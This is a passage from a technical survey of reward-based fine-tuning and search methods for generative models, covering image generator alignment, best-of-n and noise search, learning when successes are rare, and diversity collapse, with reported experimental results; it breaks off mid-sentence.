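*Aligning One-Step Generative Models with Reward-Weighted Transport Distillation* (Wang, Cheng and Ying, 2026) introduces RWTD, which moves each generated image toward images that have already scored well, without estimating the reward gradient. For each prompt, the current generator and a frozen copy of the original each produce 24 images. Each image gets a weight proportional to exp(R/β), scaled so that the current generator's images have a total weight of 0.85 and the original's 0.15.

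The current images start with equal weights. An optimal-transport algorithm rearranges that weight into the reward-weighted set while keeping the squared distance it moves small, as measured in the representation space of a pretrained vision network. Each image's target is the average of the images that receive its weight. Training then moves the generator's output for the same noise a fifth of the way to that target. Gradients pass through the vision network and the generator but not through the reward.

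A one-dimensional example shows why the transport step matters. Suppose four current images lie at positions 0, 1, 10 and 11, with reward weights of 0.1, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.4, and ignore the original generator's images. The plan with the least total movement shifts each low-weight image toward its better neighbour, from 0 to 0.6 and from 10 to 10.6, and leaves the other two in place. If we paired each image with a random draw from the weighted set, every image's average destination would be 5.8, far from all four starting positions. In experiments, random pairing lowered PickScore, a prediction of human preference, from 22.75 before training to 22.70, while transport raised it to 23.02. Random pairing did better on a separate aesthetic score.

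Mixing in the current generator's images changes the target. In the five-output example at β = 1, the tilted distribution gives a correct output with probability 0.73. If we repeatedly tilt a mixture with 15% of its weight on the original model, that probability settles at 0.94, and the correct outputs keep their original proportions relative to each other. With graded rewards, the mixture also favours the highest-scoring outputs more strongly than ordinary tilting does.

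Wang and colleagues tested RWTD on GenEval, a benchmark that checks whether images contain the requested objects with the right counts, colours and positions. RWTD raised the score of a one-step SANA Sprint generator from 0.73 to 0.80. The score levelled off near 0.77 when training used only the original generator's images as targets. In a separate experiment on human preferences, using only the current generator's images as targets lowered even the training reward, from 30.31 to 28.50.

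About half of the GenEval gain came from placing objects correctly (0.54 to 0.73), while counting barely improved (0.59 to 0.61). The training reward used the same kind of object detection as the benchmark and gave partial credit for partly correct images. The result therefore shows that RWTD can raise a black-box reward, but it is weaker evidence that RWTD improves general image quality or works with rewards that are always 0 or 1.

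Black-box FAV stayed at 0.73 on the same task, despite making four times as many reward calls per training step as RWTD. It made about eight calls per generated image, compared with 32 in FAV's own experiment, so noisier estimates may partly explain the result.

*Reward-Guided Fine-Tuning of One-Step Generative Models via Wasserstein Gradient Flow* (Hwang, Han and colleagues, 2026) also combines reward weights with a penalty on how far images move. It trains the generator against a second network, much as in adversarial training, instead of using an explicit transport plan. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs, a reward for images that compress poorly rose from 1.30 to 1.62, while FID, a measure of distance from real images, worsened from 2.90 to 55.9. Some of that worsening is unavoidable, since typical photographs compress better than the images this reward favors. With the opposite reward,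 for images that compress well, the method reached −0.95, which is worse than the −0.86 reached by plain reward-weighted regression. Both had FIDs above 160, so neither result is of much practical use.

### Comparison with the real gradient

Wang and colleagues also trained SANA Sprint on HPSv2, a network that predicts human preferences. HPSv2 is differentiable, so the experiment shows what a method loses by ignoring the gradient.

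| | Uses the reward's gradient | HPSv2 | GenEval | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 30.31 | 0.73 | – |
| Direct backpropagation | Yes | 37.02 | 0.62 | 315 |
| FAV | Yes | 35.74 | 0.72 | 123 |
| RWTD | No | 32.45 | 0.75 | 121 |

Direct backpropagation raised the training reward about three times as much as RWTD did, but it damaged the generator's ability to follow prompts. Because the models ended at very different rewards, this doesn't show that the gradient itself is harmful. RWTD might do similar damage if it raised the reward as much.

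In the FAV experiments, direct backpropagation raised a four-step generator's aesthetic score from 4.80 to 6.58 but lowered a measure of image diversity from 0.83 to 0.55. FAV used the same reward's gradient and reached a similar score, 6.61, with diversity at 0.75. Staying close to the original generator's images therefore seems to matter more for diversity than avoiding the gradient.

With many-step generators, direct backpropagation has to pass through every denoising step. In *Simple Endpoint Reward Finetuning*, Passaro, Ruscio and colleagues (2026) point out that this uses a lot of memory and makes gradients unstable. They instead compute the gradient only at the finished image and apply the same direction at earlier, noisier stages, a shortcut that McAllister and colleagues also use.

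### Best-of-n selection

The simplest way to use a frozen generator is to draw n outputs, score them and keep the best. In the five-output example, the best of four is correct with probability 0.94, which is the base model's pass@4. If we choose at random among the correct samples, the correct outputs keep their relative proportions. Best-of-4 then gives exactly the tilted distribution at β = 0.37, without any training.

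Selection can't take the outputs arbitrarily far from the base model:

KL(best-of-n || base) ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n

We can derive this by ordering all possible outputs by score and defining u as the share of the base model's probability below a given output. If each output has negligible probability, u is uniform between 0 and 1 for a random sample. The highest of n such values has density n · uⁿ⁻¹, so the KL is the average of log n + (n − 1) · log u under that density. The average of log u is −1/n, which gives the formula. Ties and outputs with substantial probability can only lower the KL. At n = 4 the bound is 0.64, while the KL in the example is 0.46.

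The bound grows only with the logarithm of n, and the reward usually grows slowly too. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 16 samples averages about 1.8 standard deviations above the mean and the best of 256 about 2.8, so drawing sixteen times as many samples adds only about one standard deviation. In the FAV experiments, choosing the best of 256 images gave an aesthetic score of 5.68 and took 28.6 seconds per image. The FAV-trained generator scored 6.61 and took 0.1 seconds per image, though its images were less varied (0.75 against 0.82).

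### Searching the input noise

Best-of-n doesn't use the scores of earlier samples to guide later ones. *Sample-Efficient Optimisation over the Outputs of Generative Models* (Willis, Duckworth and colleagues, 2025) shows that noise vectors pointing in similar directions tend to produce images or proteins with similar scores. A search can therefore start from noise that produced high-scoring outputs and refine it.

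The search has to keep the noise similar to what the generator was trained on. A vector of D independent standard normal numbers almost always has a length near √D when D is large. The sum of two such vectors has a length near √(2D), which practically never occurs in training. Willis and colleagues combine several sampled vectors using weights whose squares add up to 1, which keeps the length near √D.

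Three starting vectors give a two-dimensional search space, even for a video generator whose noise has 4.3 million dimensions. In one example, three starting images scored 1.31, 1.61 and 1.64 for how well they matched a prompt, and the best image in the space they defined scored 1.96. A dense grid search found that image, but standard optimisers also found substantially better images than ordinary sampling did, with 100 to 1,000 evaluations.

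Trust-region noise search works on the full noise vector:

1. Spend about 20% of the budget on random noise and keep the best few vectors as centres.
2. Around each centre, propose new vectors by changing a random subset of its numbers, with the size of the changes limited by that centre's region.
3. Generate and score the outputs. Enlarge a region after repeated improvements and shrink it after repeated failures.
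4. Move the centres to the best vectors found so far, and repeat from step 2 until the budget runs out.

Moving the centres shifts effort from exploring several areas to refining the most promising ones. The paper reports better results on images, small molecules and proteins than other search methods achieve with the same amount of computation.

Noise search, unlike best-of-n, works better on continuous outputs than on text, because a small change to the sampler's random numbers either leaves the text unchanged or swaps a word.

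### Training a network to correct the noise

Kim, Kim and Ye (2026), in *Learning Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Few-Step Generative Models*, train a network to do the search in one step. Their method, LeNO, takes a noise vector z and a prompt, predicts a correction μ, and forms

z′ = z + ημ + σε, rescaled to the length of z

where ε is fresh normal noise, η sets the size of the correction and σ the amount of randomness. The frozen generator turns z′ into the output.

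The correction is sampled from a known normal distribution, so its probability is easy to compute even though the image's is not. LeNO can therefore use GRPO, comparing several corrections of the same starting noise. Training also penalises η²|μ|²/(2σ²), whose average is an upper bound on the KL from the corrected noise to ordinary noise. The network takes both the prompt and the starting noise as input. A version given only the prompt stopped improving early, because one correction can't suit every starting noise.

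The correction network has 35,000 parameters in a two-dimensional toy problem. For images and proteins, it is a copy of the generator with small trainable adapters, so each output takes two network passes instead of one. The table shows results for SDXL-Turbo, a one-step image generator, on three learned rewards. ZeNO runs a separate noise search for each image.

| | Network passes per image | Aesthetic score | PickScore | ImageReward |
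|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 1 | 5.34 | 21.93 | 0.76 |
| LeNO | 2 | 5.46 | 22.72 | 1.02 |
| Best-of-800 | 800 | 5.71 | 22.99 | 1.20 |
| ZeNO | 800 | 5.75 | 23.04 | 1.26 |
| LeNO, best of 50 | 100 | 5.95 | 23.19 | 1.44 |

LeNO alone achieved 32% to 74% of the improvement that best-of-800 achieved, depending on the reward. Combining LeNO with selection beat both searches on all three rewards while using an eighth of the passes.

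The case for LeNO is stronger for proteins, where scoring is slow. One program designs amino-acid sequences for a protein backbone, another predicts how they fold, and the reward measures how closely the predictions match the backbone. LeNO raised the share of backbones that passed from 15% to 31% with a smaller generator and from 29% to 42% with a larger one. ZeNO reached 28% and 40%, using 480 reward calls per backbone. With the larger generator, however, ZeNO had a lower average error than LeNO (2.60 ångströms against 2.95). LeNO's backbones were slightly less varied than the original generator's.

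### Paying once or paying every time

Search pays for its reward calls again with every output, while training pays for them in advance.

| | Reward calls in training | Reward calls per output |
|---|---|---|
| Images, best-of-256 | 0 | 256 |
| Images, FAV with the real gradient | 25,600 | 0 |
| Images, RWTD on GenEval | 844,800 | 0 |
| Proteins, ZeNO | 0 | 480 |
| Proteins, LeNO | 36,000 | 0 |

Training LeNO takes as many calls as ZeNO needs for 75 backbones. Training FAV takes as many calls as best-of-256 needs for 100 images, and training RWTD takes as many as best-of-256 needs for 3,300 images. These figures exclude the training computation itself, which took 197 GPU-hours for RWTD on GenEval, and the methods are not compared at equal quality.

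Search is usually the better choice for someone who needs a few excellent molecules, while training is better for a company that serves millions of images. Search is also better when the reward keeps changing, because it can use a new reward immediately, whereas a trained generator or correction network needs more training for each one.

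## Finding outputs better than the model already produces

Training on a model's own samples works only if some of them score better than others. Researchers disagree about how often a model produces outputs good enough to learn from. Some think reward training mainly increases the probability of outputs that were already the most likely, while others think it can make good outputs more common even if they were very unlikely before. If the first group is right, more sampling won't help much, and someone has to supply a correction, a hint or an easier problem.

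### Peaked translation models

The argument began in machine translation. Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* that pretrained translation models are peaked, meaning they put most of their probability on a few tokens at each step. Policy gradient methods sample from the same model, typically 1 to 20 times, so they rarely try anything but the top few tokens. If those tokens earn some reward, training reinforces them, even when a less probable token would earn more.

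One simulation tested whether REINFORCE could make a target token the most probable of 30,715 in a single word choice, with starting probabilities from a real translation model. The target earned a reward of 2, the other tokens in the initial top ten earned 1, and the rest earned 0. The target became the most probable token within 100,000 steps only if it had started in second place. If it started below fourth place, its probability hardly rose even after a million steps. In the real translation model, when the first choice was wrong, the right token was in fourth place or lower about half the time.

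In a full German-English translation system, training on BLEU raised the score from 30.31 to 30.73, while giving every translation a reward of 1 raised it to 30.72. A constant reward contains no information about quality, and its expected gradient is zero. Single updates still tend to sharpen the distribution, because a token with probability 0.9 gains a little probability the nine times in ten it is sampled and loses a lot the one time it isn't. Choshen and colleagues suspected that this sharpening, not the reward, had improved the translations.

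In *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021) varied how peaked the model's output distribution was by changing the sampling temperature, which flattens the distribution when above 1 and sharpens it when below 1. They trained one model on the same kind of text as before and another on a new kind. The table shows the BLEU score and how much the top token's probability rose.

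| Training | Familiar text: rise | Familiar text: BLEU | New text: rise | New text: BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 34.12 | – | 20.35 |
| Policy gradient | 25% | 34.24 | 89% | 22.62 |
| Temperature 0.8 | 30% | 34.26 | 95% | 23.82 |
| Temperature 1.2 | 17% | 34.15 | 79% | 21.58 |
| Average-reward baseline | 28% | 34.40 | 95% | 24.53 |
| Constant reward | 1% | 34.13 | 115% | 20.35 |

On new text, the constant reward produced the most peaked model but no improvement, so sharpening can't explain the gains from other rewards. On familiar text there was little to gain with any reward, which may be why a constant one had looked just as good. The case for more exploration is weaker, because a higher temperature moved more of the right tokens out of the lowest ranks but gave a worse BLEU score on new text than a lower one.

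Both papers use older methods that estimate the policy gradient from one sample per sentence and give partial credit for resembling a reference. Current reasoning models are usually trained by comparing groups of samples, each scored as right or wrong. With such a reward, the first thing to know is how often the model succeeds before training starts.

### How often current models succeed

On many training problems, a model's own attempts hardly ever succeed. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) gave a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model 32 attempts at each problem in DAPO-MATH-17K, a standard problem set for reward training. All 32 attempts failed on more than half of the problems. *What Broke & Why* describes a run that spent 156 steps on a task its base model never solved, and recommends stopping if the first few steps produce no group of attempts with mixed results.

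Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, measured how much success RL needs. They trained small language models from scratch on 9 million text games. In one example, a key usually opens a chest, but sometimes the lock has changed and only another tool works. They controlled how often the training games showed a timely switch to the other tool, then trained the models with a form of GRPO.

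Each run tended to learn to switch for all nine test rules or for none. The best predictor of whether a run learned was the expected number of groups in which at least one attempt switched and won, which can be calculated before training. A run had a 10% chance of learning when this number was about 10, a 50% chance at 35 and a 90% chance at 80. The number of successful attempts predicted less well, because a second success in the same group adds little. With 102,400 attempts in total, nine of ten runs learned with groups of 4, but one of ten learned with groups of 256.

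When the switch appeared in only 1 of 232 relevant decisions in the training games, no run learned it on the usual budget, and training made the switch even rarer. With four or eight times the budget, 15 of 20 runs learned it. The threshold of 35 applies to this game and to models of at most 85 million parameters, so it isn't a rule for large models. But the experiment shows that a behaviour can seem impossible to learn when it only needs more samples.

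Similar evidence comes from mathematics. Earlier researchers had labelled some prompts unlearnable because the model occasionally solved them but didn't seem to improve. Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model and found that its reward on these prompts did rise, by 0.042 per 100 steps, compared with 0.112 on prompts labelled learnable. The labelling procedure had also excluded 218 prompts for never earning a reward, but the model solved 116 of them at least once when later sampled 128 times on each.

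It is harder to tell whether training lets a model solve problems that it could not solve at all before. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) compared 20 released reasoning models with their starting models on physics and mathematics. Solving problems that the starting model had got wrong in all eight attempts added at most 2.1 percentage points to accuracy, after subtracting problems that only the starting model solved. Most of the improvement came from finishing within the token limit or from being right more reliably.

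*AuXSpec* (2026) is a counterexample. It trained a 27-billion-parameter model to write program specifications that a computer can check. Within 256 samples, the model solved 33 problems only after reinforcement learning and one only before it. Yang's starting models had already learned long reasoning from other models, so reward training may have had less to add. Also, 256 failures don't prove that a model can't solve a problem, since a model with a 0.2% success rate has a 60% chance of failing 256 times in a row.

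### Remedies and the information they need

| Remedy | Extra information | Results on hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Higher temperature, entropy bonus | None | Little or no benefit |
| Parameter noise | None | Promising on a small model, little tested |
| Easier problems | Related problems the model sometimes solves | Good if closely related, harmful if not |
| Hints | Part of a solution, during training | Good on the training problems, mixed on new ones |
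| Corrected answers | A known answer or a capable corrector | Good for labelling, poor for long reasoning |

Adding randomness is the easiest remedy, but it has worked badly. Qu and colleagues collected problems that their model had failed 128 times in a row, then tried an entropy bonus, a higher clipping limit and an objective that rewards pass@k directly. None made more problems solvable than ordinary training, and the first two made the model's token choices increasingly random. In *BaNEL*, Lee, Amos and Fanti (2025) raised the temperature to 1.1 and 1.2 on one school mathematics question. The success rates were 0.05% and 0.06%, well inside the margin of error for the unchanged model. Extra randomness disturbs steps the model would have got right, which may be why it helps so little in long answers.

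Choshen and colleagues suggested adding noise to the parameters instead. Evolution strategies do this, and they improved the smallest model trained on Countdown, which policy gradients barely improved.

Adding easier problems to the training set can help a model solve problems it never solves at first. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to find a path through a graph with ten branches of ten nodes each. The model's success rate stayed at zero under four training methods, including one that scored intermediate steps and one that encouraged variety. When half of the training problems had five branches of five nodes, the model learned to solve the hard version too. Graphs with only two branches didn't help, because the model learned to explore two branches and stop. Graphs with very short branches didn't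 help either, because the model could look up the answer without searching. Mixing all the sizes together worked, so the right difficulty didn't have to be known in advance.

Qu and colleagues got the opposite result with competition mathematics. The table gives success rates in per cent on the hard training problems.

| Training | One attempt | 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 7.4 |
| 256 hard problems | 13.6 | 32.9 |
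| Hard, plus 256 easy problems | 8.2 | 23.8 |
| Hard, plus 1,000 easy problems | 2.2 | 25.1 |
| Hard, with partial solutions | 15.5 | 42.5 |
| Hard, with partial solutions, plus 1,000 easy | 14.0 | 36.4 |
| Imitation of full human solutions | 2.0 | 12.4 |

They attribute the harm from easy problems to interference, in which training keeps improving what already earns a reward at the expense of everything else. When they trained on just one hard problem and one easy one, learning was slightly faster if the easy problem was closely related to the hard one and much slower if it was unrelated. This probably explains the disagreement, since all the graph problems need the same search procedure, while two competition problems may have nothing in common.

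*POPE*, short for privileged on-policy exploration, uses the partial solutions listed in the table. For each hard problem, it takes a human solution and finds a short opening section from which the model succeeds at least once. Half of the training prompts include this section as a hint, with an instruction to continue from it, and half contain only the problem. The model trains only on its own output, never on the human text. Once the model can finish a problem from the middle, an attempt without the hint only has to reach a similar point. To test this explanation, Qu and colleagues told the model not to restate any of the hint. It then did better with hints and worse without them, as expected if restating the early steps is what lets the model apply what it learned with hints to problems without them.

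Ordinary training on the hard problems alone worked surprisingly well, given that they were chosen because the model never solved them. The starting success rate of 0.6% suggests that the model could already solve many of them occasionally, since at that rate it would fail 128 times in a row almost half the time. Hints added only two points at one attempt but ten points at 16 attempts, and they helped most when easy problems were included.

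A hint helps by raising the chance of a first success. *QuestA* (2025) proves that a model with success rate p has a constant chance of receiving no update even after about 1/p samples. With exactly 1/p samples, that chance is about 37%. If a hint raises p from 0.1% to 10%, the chance that a group of eight samples contains a success rises from 0.8% to 57%.

A hint can also be a suggestion instead of the start of a solution. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the problem of finding every base b above 9 in which 17 divides 97. In base b, these numbers equal b + 7 and 9b + 7. Since 9b + 7 = 9(b + 7) − 56, b + 7 must divide 56, which leaves b = 21 and b = 49. Someone who knows the solution could suggest rewriting 9b + 7 in terms of b + 7 without giving the answer.

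*Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a second model to write such hints from a reference solution and a failed attempt. The method uses hints only when every attempt in a group fails, and it discards hints that reveal the answer. *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the Chinese company Baidu used hints to train a large production model, adding parts of a solution to hard prompts and revealing less as training progressed.

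It is less clear that hints improve performance on new problems. In Qu and colleagues' experiments, accuracy on HMMT, a difficult student competition, was 37.8% after training with hints and 31.0% after training without them. Yang trained an 8-billion-parameter model on physics problems it almost never solved, and tried five ways of supplying the physical setup. None was clearly better than ordinary reinforcement learning on unseen problems.

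Complete answers contain the most information but aren't necessarily the best training targets. On some labelling tasks, using GROOT's corrections worked better than contrasting the model's own outputs. But in the mathematics experiment, imitating full human solutions reduced accuracy on the 2025 AIME from 48% to 34%. Human solutions are written very differently from a model's own reasoning, and imitating them seems to have disrupted skills the model already had.

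### The arithmetic of rare success

If each sample succeeds with probability p, the first success takes 1/p samples on average. To have a 95% chance of at least one success, the number of samples needed is

n = log(0.05) / log(1 − p)

which is close to 3/p when p is small. The last two columns give the time for n samples, scored one after another.

| Success rate | Average to first success | For a 95% chance | One second per score | One week per score |
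|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 29 | 29 seconds | 7 months |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 2,995 | 50 minutes | 57 years |
| 0.001% | 100,000 | about 300,000 | 3.5 days | 5,700 years |

A success rate of 0.001% is manageable with a fast checker, but even 0.1% is too low when each check is a week-long laboratory assay, unless the laboratory can run many assays at once. At 0.1%, a 95% chance of at least one success requires 2,995 samples, which would take 57 years to test one at a time. Testing 100 at a time would cut that to 30 weeks, but the laboratory would still have to pay for all 2,995 assays.

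One success is also far too few to train on. If the threshold of 35 successful groups applied to another task, groups of eight at a success rate of 0.1% would require about 35,000 scores. That is about ten hours of scoring at one second each, or almost 700 years at one week each.

### Learning from failures alone

BaNEL, short for Bayesian Negative Evidence Learning, is designed for tasks where successes almost never occur and each score is expensive. Lee and Fanti (2025), in *Learning from failure to tackle extremely hard problems*, give the example of designing a drug, where scoring a candidate can require laboratory work or a clinical trial. The method spends extra computation on learning from past failures so that it needs fewer scores:

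1. Sample a batch of outputs from the generator and score them. Stop if any succeeds.
2. Train a second generative model on the failures by maximum likelihood.
3. Generate a larger batch of new candidates. For each one, divide its probability under the base model by its probability under the failure model.
4. Reject the candidates with the lowest ratios, which resemble past failures, without scoring them.
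5. Train the generator on the remaining candidates, starting again from the base model's parameters, and score them. Repeat from step 2.

In the five-output example, a failure model trained on unlimited failures would give y₄ and y₅ probability 0.5 each and the correct outputs zero. The ratio is then 0.25/0.5 = 0.5 for the wrong outputs and infinite for the correct ones, so rejecting every output with a ratio below 1 leaves exactly the filtered model. With only a few hundred failures, the filter has to generalise, and it favours outputs that are likely under the base model but unlike the failures seen so far.

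If a filter rejects a share q of the candidates and all of those are failures, the success rate among the remaining candidates rises from p to p/(1 − q). Rejecting half of the candidates can therefore at most double the success rate. A filter that also rejects some successes still raises the rate, as long as successes are rarer among the candidates it rejects than among those it keeps.

Lee and colleagues tested BaNEL on three tasks, with a limit of about 7,500 scores, and removed every success from the training data. In the first, a model trained on handwritten zeros had to produce an image exactly matching one of 50,000 sixes. In the second, a model had to write addition problems that another small model would get wrong. They compared BaNEL with random network distillation (RND), which uses a network trained on earlier outputs to detect unfamiliar ones and give them a bonus. The results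 come from five runs.

| Task | Before | RND, mean | BaNEL, mean | BaNEL, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros to sixes | 8 × 10⁻²⁶ | 1.1 × 10⁻²³ | 1.1 × 10⁻²¹ | 1.0 × 10⁻²² |
| Addition problems | 0.04% | 0.08% | 11.1% | 4.9% |
| Addition, no leading zeros | 0.04% | 0.05% | 2.9% | 0.9% |

The third task used six school mathematics questions that a 0.5-billion-parameter model solved between 0.01% and 0.3% of the time. BaNEL beat RND on four, matched it on one using a sixth as many scores, and did worse on one.

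The addition problems from BaNEL that the other model got wrong followed two patterns: numbers with leading zeros, and sums with long chains of carrying, such as 99999999 + 9. The researchers used these patterns to write a script that generated problems of each kind, and the other model got over 99% of them wrong.

But the filter can't explain most of that gain. In the main addition experiment, it rejected only about 8 of every 258 candidates. Rejecting that few can raise the success rate by a factor of at most 1.032 per round, or about 2.5 over the whole run, but the average rate rose by a factor of 278. Retraining the generator on a few hundred of its own samples probably caused much of the remaining gain by pushing it toward unusual outputs. Running the same loop with random rejections would show how much the failure model contributes.

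The tests also don't show that BaNEL would beat a method that can use successes. At a success rate of 0.04%, 7,500 samples contain three successes on average, but any successes were deliberately discarded. Only the image task had a success rate too low for any method to find a success. BaNEL improved that rate 13,500-fold on average, but finding a six would still take about 10²¹ samples.

More computation improved BaNEL's results for a fixed number of scores. On the image task, BaNEL worked best with 50 training passes over each batch of failures and did worse than RND with fewer than ten. Its success rate often peaked partway through a run and then fell, and without any successes there is no way to tell when the peak has passed.

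Even the 7,500 evaluations BaNEL uses would be a lot for a slow assay. If each took a week, running them one at a time would take 144 years. But BaNEL scores candidates in 30 batches of 250, so a laboratory that could test a whole batch at once would need about 30 weeks.

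## Why outputs become less varied, and whether solutions are lost

Reward training can also make a model lose good outputs it used to produce. It raises pass@1 but often lowers pass@k for large k. As *Beyond the Best Guess* recounts, Yue and colleagues first reported in 2025 that a base model can overtake its reward-trained version when both get enough attempts. Other groups have since reproduced the finding. The underlying loss of variety is usually called diversity collapse. Researchers disagree about its cause and whether reward training adds abilities or only concentrates the ones a model already has.

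### Higher accuracy, lower coverage

Kruszewski and colleagues measured the trade-off on Lean proofs. They started from DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a 7-billion-parameter model, and a set of 10,000 solvable problems. They held out 200 of the problems for testing and sampled 256 proofs for each. GRPO without a KL penalty had a much higher pass@1 than the base model, but the base model had overtaken it by pass@16.

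After GRPO training, the model solved many problems at least 80% of the time that the base model had solved only some of the time. For other problems that the base model had sometimes solved, the trained model produced no correct proof in 256 attempts. Training with a strong KL penalty (β = 0.1) improved results on fewer problems, but left only three previously solved problems without a correct proof.

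α-DPG, which moves from forward KL toward reverse KL as α rises from 0 to 1, showed the same trade-off. At α = 0.25 it had the best pass@256 of all the methods and still clearly beat the base model at pass@1. At α = 0.999 it was generally better than GRPO, but at large k the base model matched or overtook every version with α at 0.75 or above. A rival method that gives extra weight to unlikely correct proofs had a higher pass@1 than α = 0.25 but fell behind it from pass@4 onward. All the problems came from a set chosen to be solvable, so training had few new ones to gain, and the experiment is better at measuring losses than gains.

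Ba and colleagues found similar losses outside theorem proving. They trained three models on GSM8K with GRPO and tested each on six tasks. Both pass@16 and pass@32 ended below the base model's in 15 of the 18 combinations of model and task, including GSM8K itself for all three models. Reward training doesn't always lower coverage below the base model's, though. GRPO slightly raised average pass@1, pass@16 and pass@32 for a fourth model trained on harder mathematics.

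These losses mean that the success rate must have fallen on some problems. Less variety among the correct answers to one problem can't explain them, because any correct answer counts toward pass@k. The success rate could fall if training makes the most likely approach more likely on every problem, including those where it is wrong.

Suppose a model takes the right approach with probability 0.8 on two problems and 0.2 on a third. We can imitate how training sharpens the model by raising the probabilities of the right and wrong approaches to the fourth power and renormalising. The probability of the right approach rises to 0.996 on the first two problems and falls to 0.004 on the third. Average pass@1 rises from 0.60 to 0.67, while average pass@16 falls from 0.99 to 0.69.

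*Beyond the Best Guess* compared a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model before and after reinforcement learning, and found 106 problems on three benchmarks that only the base model solved. On more than a quarter of them, the trained model's answers had almost no entropy, meaning it gave the same wrong answer nearly every time.

### A model that cannot match its target

Kruszewski and colleagues attribute the loss of variety to the reverse KL, which only slightly penalizes a model for missing many of the target's outputs. If the model can't match the tilted distribution exactly, the objective may score a narrow model that is almost always right better than a more varied one, as it does at small β in Dymetman's comparison of two candidates.

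Dymetman also observed this in a model small enough for exact calculation. The model generates sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of 0, 1 and 2, and the checker accepts a sequence if its first and last tokens are the same. Nine of the 27 possible sequences pass. The model chooses each token based only on the one before it, so it can't use the first token when choosing the third.

Repeating the same token three times is one reliable way to pass. At β = 0.2, training put 97% of the probability on 000, 111 and 222. At β = 0.1, it put 97% on 000 alone, leaving almost none for the other eight correct sequences.

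The same model could have matched the filtered model much more closely, but the version with the lowest forward KL passes the checker only about 39% of the time, compared with 35% for the base model. Minimizing forward KL preserves variety here but loses most of the possible gain in accuracy.

Training can collapse even when the model has enough capacity. When Dymetman let the model see both earlier tokens, it could represent the filtered model exactly, yet training still collapsed at small β. Starting from a solution found at a moderate β greatly reduced the collapse. The result therefore depended on the path training took as well as on where the best solution lay.

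GX-Chen and colleagues dispute the usual account for a related reason. The labels "mode-seeking" and "mass-covering" describe how models behave when they are too simple to fit the target, such as a single bell curve fitted to two peaks. In their simulations, a flexible model came close to the whole target under either direction of KL. Real language models are very flexible but can't always represent the filtered model, so they fall between these two cases.

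The Lean results don't settle the matter either. A low α changes which imperfect model is best, but it also gives rare correct outputs more weight at every update, which would preserve variety even in a model that could match the target. Kruszewski and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the two effects. They suggest starting training at a low α and raising it gradually. If the final model kept more variety than one trained at the high value throughout, that would show that the training path affects variety.

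Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, also blame reverse KL. Their method, DMPO, adds a term to GRPO that pulls the model's relative preferences within each group of samples toward a distribution based on the rewards. On a set of hard optimisation problems such as route planning, it raised average solution quality from 40.1% to 43.9%. The derivation begins with forward KL, but the method uses a squared difference and compares only outputs the model has sampled. If several outputs have equal rewards, the term pulls their per-token likelihoods together. This would counteract several possible causes of collapse, so DMPO's success doesn't show that reverse KL caused it.

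### A target that is already narrow

GX-Chen and colleagues locate the problem in the target itself. Under the tilted distribution, two outputs compare as follows:

log( tilted(y₁) / tilted(y₂) ) = log( base(y₁) / base(y₂) ) + ( R(y₁) − R(y₂) ) / β

Suppose the base model gives two outputs the same probability and their rewards differ by 0.1. At β = 0.001, a common setting, the target distribution makes the higher-reward output e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³, times as likely as the other. A model that matched this target perfectly would practically never produce the slightly worse output, even if the difference came from noise in the reward.

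With equal rewards, the last term is zero, so no value of β raises a rare correct answer relative to a common one.

Their remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), changes the rewards so that the target gives all good outputs the same probability. In each batch, it picks an anchor z, the output with the highest base probability among those whose reward reaches a threshold. Every good output y then gets the reward

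R(z) + β · ( log base(z) − log base(y) )

while outputs below the threshold keep their ordinary reward. In the five-output example with β = 0.1, the anchor is y₂ and keeps its reward of 1. The rewards of y₃ and y₁ rise to 1.02 and 1.08. These small bonuses exactly cancel the differences in base probability, so the target gives each correct output a probability of about one third.

In one test, a 3-billion-parameter model had to pick 1 or 2 at random and received a reward of 1 for either answer. With an ordinary KL penalty, all but one of the runs ended up producing only 1s or only 2s. With MARA, many runs produced both numbers about equally often and learned the required format just as well.

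MARA helped less on more realistic tasks. On open-ended requests, it scored higher than GRPO according to a reward model not used in training, but its answers were no more varied in meaning. In molecule design, it increased the number of distinct high-scoring molecules by 4% to 12%, but did not find a clearly broader range of chemical structures. MARA's target also brings back the problem of padded proofs. It makes all good outputs equally likely, so a proof full of nonsense comments gets the same probability as the clean version. The risk may be small in practice, since a model rarely samples such padding.

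A narrow target explains collapse best when rewards are graded. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that training an image generator on a model of human preferences makes its pictures for a prompt increasingly alike in subject and composition. When β is low, small differences in predicted preference are enough to cause this. The paper's remedy, DRIFT, leaves outlying rewards out of each update, adds noise to the prompt's representation and rewards images that differ from others in their group. At equal reward, its images were 4% to 81% more diverse than those of competing methods.

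A narrow target can't explain why a model trained on a right-or-wrong reward stops solving some problems that the base model sometimes solves. Tilting the base model's distribution toward higher reward raises the success rate on all of those problems, so a model that matched the target would have a higher pass@k than the base model at every k.

It doesn't fully explain the runs with the numbers 1 and 2 either. The base model was more likely to output 1, and the target keeps that bias without increasing it. Most of the collapsed runs settled on 1, but any that settled on 2 shifted probability toward 2, which the target never does. Something in the training process must have amplified the differences.

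### Frequent answers that gain faster

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that policy gradients favour whatever is already common. When a model consists of one logit per output, each logit changes at a rate equal to its output's probability times its advantage. The ratio between outputs i and j therefore changes at the rate

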